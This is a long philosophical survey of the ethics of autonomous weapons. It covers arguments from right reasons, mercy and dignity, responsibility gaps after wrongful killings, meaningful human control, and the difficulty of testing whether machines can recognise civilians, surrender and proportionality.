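### Killing for the right reasons

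Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, found earlier objections to the weapons unconvincing and offered two of their own. One of the three is the Bradley Strawser who defended remotely piloted drones. The objection from reasons does not depend on how well the machine performs:

1. Killing someone in war is fully justified only if the killer acts for the reasons that make the killing right, such as the need to stop a wrongful threat.
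2. To act for a reason, one must be able to treat something as a reason. A machine has no beliefs or attitudes with which to do this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, it therefore does not act for the right reasons, even if the victim is liable to attack.
4. There is always a serious moral objection to using such weapons to kill, though other considerations can outweigh it.

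The first premise draws on the old requirement that soldiers fight with a right intention. Purves and colleagues support it with the case of a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He shoots only people he may lawfully shoot, yet something seems wrong with what he does, and with a policy of recruiting people like him. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. They argue that if we would be uneasy about deploying an army of such soldiers, we should be uneasy about deploying machines, which are like them in this respect.

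One reply is that these cases show a fault in the soldier's character and not in the killing. Leveringhaus distinguishes theories of killing that focus on the killer's intentions from those that focus on whether the target is liable. On the second kind of theory, a liable target has no complaint about the killer's state of mind, or about the killer having no mind.

Another reply is that the commander's reasons are enough. The officer in the first section launched a drone to stop an armoured attack, which may be an excellent reason, and nobody expects a bullet to have reasons. Riesen similarly argues on the Blog of the APA that machines can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes, and that morality belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Heller likewise holds that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only execute rules that people have given them. Renic and Schwarz call such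 observations true but incomplete, because engineers train the software as well as programming it, and its classifications are approximations that nobody specified one by one. The debate continued in a journal symposium on Heller's critique, to which Schwarz and Renic (2025) contributed *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*.

A defender of the right-reasons argument can say that the officer had a reason to attack armoured vehicles in general, but none that took account of this vehicle and its crew. Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of that answer. A landmine that could recognise children and refrain from exploding would face their objection because it chooses whom to kill, while a traditional mine that explodes under anyone would not. They add that the discriminating mine could still be the better weapon overall, because it would spare people who are not legitimate targets.

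In the case of Leila and Omar, Purves and colleagues would count it against the machine that it is not trying to do anything, while the careless soldier may at least be trying to stop an enemy fighter. But they allow armies to use machines that are significantly better than soldiers morally, for instance because the machines make fewer mistakes, and a fall from 10% to 2% seems to qualify. If the machine's figure were 9%, they might well send the soldier. Under their argument, then, machines must outperform people by some margin, but a complete ban is not justified. It is unclear how wide the margin should be, and a civilian in Omar's position might reasonably object to any margin, since he would run a higher risk so that his attacker could have better reasons.

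### Can moral judgement be written as rules?

The other objection from Purves and colleagues is that a computer cannot reproduce human moral judgement. They argue that no finite list of rules settles what is right in every situation, because applying any rule takes sensitivity and judgement. Since a computer can only follow rules, they conclude that one with a weapon will make moral mistakes even when all its information is correct.

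Many philosophers who disagree about much else accept the first premise. Even Mill, who believed in a single ultimate standard of morality, wrote in *Utilitarianism* that "rules of conduct cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". The law of war relies on judgement too. Heyns notes that lawyers explain proportionality in terms of "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable commander would do. A target's military value also changes from one day to the next, so a table of values prepared before the battle can go out of date.

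The premise about computers is weaker than it was in 2015, because programs that learn from examples can respond to differences that no programmer wrote down. They still run on calculations, but their billions of learned numerical settings might track human judgements even though people cannot state morality as a usable list of principles. However, a system may fail in situations unlike its training examples, and wars produce many of those. Whether machines can match human moral judgement in a particular task now looks like something to test, since philosophers cannot settle it in advance.

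A machine could correctly identify the fighter next door and still attack when the danger to Omar was excessive. If the 2% includes deaths from such attacks, it already allows for the machine's moral mistakes. If testers counted only mistaken identities, Omar's true risk is higher and the machine's advantage over the soldier is smaller. Heyns suggests asking experts to compare the results of human and machine targeting without knowing which is which. They would need to judge whether each attack was justified, as well as whether it hit the intended person.

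### Mercy and routine killing

In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show that force in war normally has to pass two tests: the attack must be legal, and a person must then think it warranted. Soldiers sometimes hold fire because a killing would be, in a phrase he quotes, lawful but awful. Leveringhaus builds a similar thought into what he calls the Argument from Human Agency:

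1. Some killings are morally undesirable even though the victim has no right to be spared.
2. A soldier can refuse to carry out such a killing. A machine attacks once it has selected its target.
3. Replacing the soldier with a machine therefore removes a chance that someone will be spared for reasons of pity or mercy.
4. That is a moral loss, which the benefits of the machine must outweigh.

A shell cannot show mercy once it is fired, but a gunner or bomber pilot must still choose to fire, usually not long before people die. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that flies for ten minutes with one that circles for two days, which leaves far more time for circumstances to change. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who defends "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapons, states the objection to them in similar terms, that a human should be deciding in the instant before the weapon takes effect because that is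 the last moment to reconsider.

One answer is to program restraint into the machines. An army could forbid them to attack anyone who was retreating, even where the law allowed it. Such a rule might spare more people than the occasional merciful soldier, but it would not cover circumstances nobody had foreseen, and commanders might remove it when it became inconvenient. Another answer is to have a person supervise the machine with enough time to call off the attack. Mercy would then still be possible, so the argument applies fully only when nobody can intervene.

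If Omar's safety is the only concern, mercy is no extra reason to send the soldier to his street. The soldier's 10% already allows for the times he holds fire out of pity for a civilian, so counting pity separately would count it twice. But the figures don't include mercy towards fighters. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers spare 12 of every 100 fighters they could lawfully kill and machines spare none. Over 100 attacks, machines would then kill eight fewer civilians and 12 more fighters than soldiers would.

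Someone who simply counts lives might now prefer the soldiers, at least if the spared fighters do not go on to kill. Leveringhaus's view suggests preferring the machines. He thinks nobody owes combatants mercy, so saving enough other lives can justify giving it up, and the eight civilians had a right not to be killed. He still puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the machines.

Renic and Schwarz are concerned with how automation affects the people who run it. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* gives the opposing view that "dehumanizing" war may not be a bad thing if machines reduce its cruelty. Renic and Schwarz answer that many of the worst killings in history were cold and systematic. They discuss colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American use of body counts in Vietnam, where pressure to report enemy dead encouraged troops to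 treat almost any Vietnamese person as an enemy. They do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

Renic and Schwarz take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken people's resistance to killing: an authority approves the violence, the work becomes routine, and the victims come to seem less than human. They argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Operators defer to a system they do not fully understand, perform a narrow technical task in seconds, and see people as patterns in data on a screen. If this is right, the weapons will make killing easier to begin and harder to question.

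The historical cases suggest that impersonal systems corrupt the people inside them, but they do not show that removing the last person makes matters worse. In colonial wars, in the camps and in Vietnam, human beings chose the victims and killed them, so a person's presence does not guarantee mercy. The closest modern parallel that Renic and Schwarz give, the American drone programme, also had human operators. Its targets widened from confirmed senior terrorists to much less important people, and Barack Obama later said that he had needed to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". A person who approves a machine's targets all day may be just as numb.

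On this view, the trouble with Omar's 2% is that it may not last. An army that finds attacks easy may accept weaker evidence about who is a fighter, and more people would then live next door to a target. Evidence from wars could support or undermine this prediction, but it would not affect the dignity and right-reasons arguments, which do not depend on it.

### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects

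None of the three arguments has much force against a gun that shoots down missiles. A missile has no dignity, nobody needs a moral reason to destroy one beyond protecting the ship, and it cannot benefit from mercy. If the gun mistakes an airliner for a missile, that is a terrible failure of accuracy or supervision. The three arguments also have little force against weapons that attack uncrewed drones and boats.

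Many critics therefore concentrate on weapons that target people. The ICRC held in 2018 that these weapons raise the most acute concerns about dignity and human agency, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a specific ban on them. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites the prohibition of anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. *Targeting People* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, also favours prohibiting attacks on people but warns that this would not address all the urgent concerns.

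The line between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects is hard to defend on grounds of dignity alone. A weapon that hunts tanks will usually kill the people inside, though nobody has considered them individually either, and the software may not represent them at all. Nor does anyone consider a bystander such as Omar more carefully when the target is a tank parked outside his house than when it is the fighter next door. Heyns thinks that incidental victims are treated as objects even more clearly than intended ones. If he is right, a weapon aimed at objects can violate dignity whenever people are in or near its target. The ICRC accepts that the ethical concerns might limit some of those weapons too.

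There are better reasons for drawing the line between people and objects. Being inside a tank is fairly good evidence that a person is liable to attack, whereas having the shape and warmth of a human body is almost no evidence. A tank's crew can also sometimes climb out and surrender, and a weapon that targets only tanks would not pursue them. A person whose body fits the target profile cannot leave it behind, so surrendering protects them only if the machine can recognise surrender. Both reasons would weaken if machines became very good at telling who is fighting and who has given up, so they cannot support a ban on targeting people that applies however accurate the machine is. Such a ban would need the dignity argument, which also counts against some weapons aimed at tanks, or a judgement that armies could not be trusted to keep to the exceptions.

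## Who is responsible when no person chose the target

The objections from dignity, reasons and mercy concern the killing itself. Another objection concerns what happens afterwards, and it too applies however accurate the weapon is. If an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known argument that this gap makes the weapons impermissible.

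### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the attack would frighten other enemy troops. It has not mistaken the soldiers for anyone else or misread its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft made the decision.

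Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths it causes. In his view, killing people when nobody can take responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify the criminals. He accepts that nobody may be responsible for a freak accident, but he objects to any weapon that by its nature typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

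He considers the programmers first. They are responsible if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

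Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold even the commander responsible when a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence the machine without determining what it does. In his view, this differs from shelling, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for the shells that land off target.

Sparrow argues that we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and punishment requires suffering we would take seriously. No foreseeable machine can suffer in that way. If one ever could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would risk a life just as sending a soldier does. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

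The argument depends mainly on excusing the commander. Hardly anyone wants to put a machine on trial, and the case for excusing the programmers mostly passes responsibility to whoever uses the weapon. If the commander is responsible, there is no gap in responsibility. Sparrow excuses the commander because the machine is highly independent. The aircraft in his example weighs reasons and makes its own decisions, and it can decide that prisoners are a nuisance. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The officer's drone in the first section only matches images to a description, so it is much closer to those weapons than to Sparrow's aircraft.

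The requirement that someone be responsible is also open to dispute. Leveringhaus points out that it matters less on theories that judge a killing only by whether the target was liable to attack. That may be right about armed fighters, but the soldiers in the surrendering column were not liable, so killing them was wrong on either view.

### Risks that commanders knowingly take

Leveringhaus also thinks Sparrow is too quick to excuse the people who deploy the weapon. They can't know exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they know it may do something unforeseen, and they launch it anyway. They thereby impose a risk on everyone in the area, and imposing it may be reasonable or reckless. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, likewise rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm.

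Sparrow had compared his machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them kill. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm and coerce the children are clearly responsible for those killings. The principle holds for legitimate tasks too. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent.

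They do accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But the case differs from that of an autonomous weapon, because an officer deploys the weapon, whereas no adult armed those boys and sent them out.

This seems a good answer to Sparrow's case, though it makes the commander responsible for taking a risk rather than for a massacre. Suppose two officers launch identical weapons on identical evidence, and only one weapon bombs a surrendering column. Both officers took the same risk. If it was reckless, both deserve blame for taking it, and if it was reasonable, it is hard to see what either did wrong. Sparrow's worry about unfairness therefore still applies to deaths that follow from a reasonable decision to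 launch.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This weakens the complaint that blaming that person is unfair, because they volunteered, and it would give a general a strong motive for caution. But a promise to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty of killing prisoners. In practice, the blame may also fall on someone junior who never volunteered. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way an operator absorbs blame for failures of the wider system, especially when the operator's approval was only a formality.

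### The comparison with a bridge

Simpson and Müller offer a way to decide when launching was reasonable. Before engineers build a bridge, someone has to decide what it must withstand, such as vehicles of up to five tons, temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees and a century of use. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level". It depends on the cost of a stronger bridge, the value of having one, and who would bear the risk of a collapse.

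This standard determines who is responsible for a collapse. Someone who drives a seven-ton lorry across is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the river rises after rain expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

Public authorities would decide how reliably an autonomous weapon must attack only legitimate targets. Engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions its licence covers. If the makers of Sparrow's aircraft never tested whether it could recognise surrender, they and the licensing authority are to blame for the soldiers' deaths. If the licence excluded places where troops were likely to surrender and the commander sent the aircraft there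 anyway, the commander is to blame.

But if the standard permits attacks on one civilian for every 100 fighters, and a civilian dies even though everyone has done their job, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame. They compare this to diverting a runaway tram from five people to one. The death infringes that person's right, but whoever diverted the tram did not act wrongly. They add that people who are not to blame may still be responsible in other ways. For instance, the maker of the malaria drug mefloquine may owe compensation to patients who hallucinate, even though selling the drug was justified.

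Simpson and Müller raise an objection to their own view with a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles gain nothing from the cars and never agreed to the danger, so whenever a car hits one of them, somebody is to blame, usually a Toad. Foreign civilians seem to be in the same position, which would make zero the only acceptable failure rate. Simpson and Müller reply that these civilians do gain if the weapon meets their condition of exposing them to less risk than human troops would. If an army can't show that reduction, it is in the same position as the Toads, and somebody is to blame whenever its weapon hits a civilian.

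The comparison between autonomous weapons and bridges has a weakness. A bridge inspector works for the people who will cross the bridge, whereas a weapons regulator works for a government that wants to win a war, and the victims are mostly foreigners. To find out whether anyone was to blame, victims' relatives may need failure figures that the army keeps secret. A bridge may face an extreme flood once in 300 years, but a weapon might face equally extreme conditions every week because enemies try to mislead it.

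### Armies and firms as responsible groups

Sometimes many people contribute to a death without any of them doing much wrong. The programmers of the officer's drone might have assumed that the army would keep it away from ambulances, while the army's testers assumed that the software could recognise ambulance markings. The officer trusted both groups. Each assumption was reasonable, but both were wrong, and the drone killed an ambulance crew.

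Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, looks for the responsible party among groups, particularly the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces and arms companies. An army or a firm can collect information, weigh options and change its procedures, and it outlasts any of its members. It could have noticed that the programmers and the testers were relying on each other. *Uncovering the gap* argues that either the responsibility gap is the familiar problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is hard to divide among individuals, or we must accept that groups themselves can be responsible. If the gap is a problem of many hands, autonomous weapons mainly worsen a difficulty that large organisations already had.

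Wood (2024), replying to another article by Taylor, argues that in almost every case one or more people are plainly responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. Talk of group responsibility could help those people avoid blame. Sparrow's test for machines is also hard for groups to pass, because a company can't suffer any more than a drone can, and when a court fines a company, its shareholders pay. But a group can do much of what Sparrow thinks someone owes the dead. Its representatives can explain its reasons to the relatives, admit a fault and change the procedure that caused it.

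A state can also pay compensation. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered Afghan civilians, the United States paid those affected. Leveringhaus mentions the case because the government paid even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command.

### Blame, guilt and compensation

The Bales case involved different kinds of responsibility, which people often treat as one. Bales was guilty of murder, and the government paid compensation for his crimes although it had not ordered them. An autonomous weapon can leave a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in the others.

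Moral blame requires some fault, such as malice, recklessness or carelessness. For most war crimes, however, a prosecutor has to prove intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who knowingly sends a machine to attack civilians is guilty in the same way as one who orders an air strike on them. An officer who launches a drone without reading its instructions, and so destroys a bus, deserves blame but may not have committed a war crime.

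Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if the commander knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit a crime or be punished for one. This appears to leave a gap in criminal responsibility, even if the commander is morally to blame. Legislators could narrow the gap by making reckless deployment a crime in its own right.

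Victims could be compensated without proof that anyone is guilty. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that she proposes this because no individual may have had the intent that criminal law requires. Peter Asaro, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, notes that the US military could sue the supplier of a bad product, but that someone the weapon wrongly targeted currently has "no real legal recourse". Governments could close this gap. Simpson and Müller suggest that holding someone legally liable for every failure, including blameless ones, might prevent many unjust deaths by giving armies and manufacturers an incentive to take care.

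The relatives may want more than money. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. On this view, an autonomous machine leaves too many people answerable rather than too few, since engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have had such a duty. The relatives could then face a dozen people who each say truthfully that they did their best, though that is still more than they would get if Sparrow is right.

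### Meaningful human control

Blame, punishment and compensation come after the victim has been harmed, so they cannot prevent that harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* reports that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci recognise another kind of responsibility gap, in which nobody is able to prevent the harm. The usual proposal for closing this gap is meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The concept is meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, according to *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022).

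Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little, so having a person present isn't enough for meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore sets two conditions for it, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if things were different. They describe a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon can hit the right targets for a while by responding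 to the wrong thing.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person must understand both things. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant any harm.

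In the earlier example, the officer sends a drone to search for armoured vehicles for an hour. The officer wants to stop an armoured attack and to spare everyone who is not part of it. If one of the vehicles were an armoured ambulance, the officer would have reason to spare it, but the drone would still attack if the ambulance matched its stored description. The drone therefore fails the tracking condition on a road full of refugees, though it might pass in empty desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to meet the condition by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving driverless cars a separate lane. Choosing an area with no ambulances has much the same effect.

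The drone passes the tracing condition if the officer knows that it can't recognise ambulances or surrender and expects to answer for the result, but not if the officer knows only that the manufacturer calls it highly accurate. Asaro thinks that commanders feel less responsible as weapons become harder to predict, and Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that they may use the machines as an excuse to give up their own judgement. Experiments can test how people actually behave when they supervise machines.

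### A ban in disguise?

Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that advocates of meaningful human control often fail to say what it would look like in practice, and that some who do say ask for too much. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded control over each attack. Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise because no autonomous weapon could meet it. It would also rule out many missile defences, which have to fire before a person could approve each shot.

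He also thinks the tracking condition is mistaken. Suppose he sets the thermostat in his office, and a colleague visits whose illness makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat can't respond to that reason for keeping the room warm, but he still controls it. If the colleague falls ill, he has used his control of the thermostat badly. He adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

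In Wood's view, people control an autonomous weapon by deciding before launch what sensors and warhead it has, where and when it is used, and how its target is described. If a weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers, a competent officer keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night when the bulldozers are parked. An officer who launches it knowing that some risk remains is responsible if it hits a bulldozer. Wood assumes that the army acts in good faith. He also excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, so his account doesn't cover the most troubling version of Sparrow's machine.

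Wood seems right that a user can control a tool that doesn't respond to reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the whole system, including its operators, to respond to reasons. An officer and a drone can together respond to the officer's reasons if the officer checks the area first and the area doesn't change. So the disagreement is largely about how long that check stays valid. It may still be valid when a shell lands thirty seconds later, but within an hour refugees could reach the road.

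Wood's own standard is also unclear. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally, but he also says that control requires enough competence to foresee the likely results. The first claim makes control so easy to achieve that requiring it would protect nobody, though it would help identify the culprit. The second is much more useful and is close to the tracing condition.

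JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that an April 2026 text by the chair of the United Nations expert group proposes more specific requirements, including a responsible chain of command and effects that people can adequately anticipate and control. The weapon must stay within a defined perimeter, it must not be able to change its mission significantly, and someone must be able to deactivate it in time. The officer's drone could meet most of these requirements in the desert, but it would fail the last one as soon as an enemy jammed the radio link. Engineers could make it abandon its mission whenever it lost contact, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to deploy such systems and then limit their abilities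 to satisfy a demand for control. But those limits may be the only thing that makes the weapon acceptable for a civilian near the road.

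## Tests of whether machines can tell who may be attacked

An officer can keep an autonomous weapon within the weapon's limits only if someone has measured what it recognises and how often it makes mistakes. Engineers can measure fairly directly how often software finds a tank in a picture. It is much harder to test whether software can tell that a man with a rifle is a civilian, that a soldier is too badly wounded to fight, or that an attack would kill too many bystanders, partly because people disagree about the right answers.

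### Scores and thresholds

A recognition system starts with sensor data, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image. Engineers train it on many examples that people have labelled, for instance as "rifle" or "no rifle", by adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs mostly match the labels. The system then scores how well each new image fits a category, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it.

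Some civilians will score higher than some fighters. A farmer carrying a long-handled tool might score 0.8, and a fighter half hidden by a wall 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 flags both of them, 0.7 flags only the farmer, and 0.9 flags neither. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer fighters therefore wrongly flags more civilians, unless engineers improve the system.

The result also depends on how many fighters there are to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are fighters. It finds 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It will flag 19 fighters and about 20 civilians, so about half of the people it flags are civilians. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the system classifies 98% of people correctly. Other thresholds might give results like these:

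| Threshold | Fighters found | Civilians wrongly flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 20 fighters, 98 civilians |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 19 fighters, 20 civilians |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 14 fighters, 2 civilians |

Let *p* be the proportion of people who are fighters, *s* the proportion of fighters the system finds, and *f* the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This is 49% in the town at the middle threshold. If the army moves the same system to a front line where half the people are fighters, it flags 475 fighters and 10 civilians, and the chance rises to 98%. A good record at the front is therefore weak evidence that the system will work well in the town. A score of 0.9 also does not mean a 90% chance that someone is a fighter, though Arkin's ethical governor used its certainty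 scores as given.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two such checks, each with the error rates of the middle threshold, would together flag 18 fighters and probably no civilians. But mistakes often have a common cause. For example, a shovel that looks like a rifle in one video frame will probably look like one in the next.

Test scores can also fall when the pictures change. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, following the original procedure closely. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the originals. Vision software has improved since then, but war changes the pictures much more than Recht's team did. Smoke, darkness and damage alter what a sensor receives, and enemies disguise themselves.

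### Recognising an object and judging a person

Machines can recognise an object as a target most easily when only armed forces use that kind of object. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that in wars between states, distinction often means recognising such objects by their radar signals, appearance or speed. He accepts that some anti-tank weapons, which search for a vehicle's sound or vibration, may attack farm or construction machinery, but expects commanders to plan around these predictable mistakes.

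Deciding whether a vehicle may be attacked can require several judgements. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, describe a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that the truck is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition. If a system got each step right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 81% of the time. A camera may not help with the last step if a tarpaulin covers the load.

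A person's status can be just as hard to see, because in many civil wars fighters wear no uniform and civilians carry guns. Wood answers that in such cases a weapon, like a soldier, should treat people as civilians until they take a direct part in the fighting. He thinks software can recognise that someone is armed and aiming at friendly troops. Lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone may also be taking a direct part, but he suggests that a cautiously programmed weapon would not attack them unless it had conclusive evidence.

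Like a high threshold, this rule protects civilians but misses many fighters. It will protect people in practice only if an army accepts missing those fighters. Also, a person aiming a gun is not always taking part in a war. A shopkeeper may be aiming at looters, and camera footage of two armed men facing each other cannot show what their quarrel is about.

### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol forbids attacking a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, assumed for the sake of argument that weapons can tell military from civilian objects, but argued that they may still fail to recognise surrender. The system has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are, including whether they have dropped their weapons, left cover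 and raised their hands. These signals also vary between countries and types of unit. He concluded that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, which people are exceptionally good at and machines are not.

Wood replies that the law does not require attackers to guess at soldiers' intentions, because soldiers who surrender have to make their intention clear. The recognised ways of doing so, such as laying down weapons and raising hands, usually also make them less dangerous. Aircraft can surrender by waggling their wings, and ships by lowering their flags. He says that machines can reliably recognise such signals and that some existing autonomous systems already can.

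He seems right about the law, but "reliably" must be defined by a number, which will depend on the conditions. A soldier with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, and one lying in a smoky trench may have no white flag. A useful test would stage surrenders by injured and partly hidden people, by day and by night. It would count how many surrenders the system missed and how often it mistook other movements for surrender.

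Enemies can cause the second of these errors deliberately. If a weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise them whenever it approaches and resume fighting when it leaves. This trick, called perfidy, is illegal. A human soldier who has been tricked can judge whether to trust the same unit again, but Sparrow thinks telling real from feigned surrender is much harder for a machine than recognising the gesture. Demanding more evidence of surrender would make the trick harder, but the weapon would then kill more people who are really surrendering.

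Recognising a signal of surrender is also only the first step. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, from DCAF, a Geneva organisation that works on the governance of armed forces, distinguishes attempted surrender from its processing and completion. A drone may recognise the attempt but be unable to take prisoners. Sparrow notes that if no troops came to collect them, the soldiers would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Each side might then come to distrust every surrender to a machine.

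He describes three standards of reliability that a weapon might have to meet: doing as well as soldiers actually do, doing as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost never attacking anyone who has surrendered. If the only aim is to reduce deaths, matching actual soldiers is enough. People who think an army owes its enemies the same care whether it sends a soldier or a machine should want at least the "reasonable effort" standard. Testing a weapon to see which standard it meets doesn't settle which one it ought to meet.

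Sparrow also considers ways armies might get around the problem, but finds that none entirely works. They could require a person to approve each attack, limit weapons to uncrewed targets or units that are firing at that moment, or have all military units carry "surrender beacons". Approval needs a radio link, for instance, and enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when a weapon came near. He is less troubled by weapons that strike soon after launch, because their targets have little time to surrender anyway. The officer's drone from the first section searches for an hour, so its targets would have time to surrender.

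Wounded soldiers may give no signal. The law protects them if their wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, but not if they fight on. Wood points out that infantry clearing a trench can see and hear things that a pilot cannot, and that the law judges both by the information reasonably available to them. A weapon with poor sensors is therefore not automatically illegal. Umbrello (2021) similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that each weapon will probably need its own standard for when a soldier counts as out of the fight.

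If an army must spare only the wounded soldiers its weapons can identify as wounded, it owes the wounded less when it sends a weapon with a bad camera. The duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm does not clearly solve this problem, because wounded soldiers are not civilians.

### Can a machine compute proportionality?

Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how far a blast will reach, and investigators can later compare these estimates with what happened. Comparing the likely deaths with the military advantage is harder. There is no agreed unit for measuring military advantage and no agreed rate for weighing it against lives, so nobody can check a program's answer the way they can check a count of people.

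In an example of Wood's, an army can attack an enemy command centre in a city with either a guided bomb or an armed drone. Five to ten civilians are usually inside. The bomb would kill everyone in the building. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but weapons less reliably, and will probably kill three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood supposes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. He concludes that the army may use the drone, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal.

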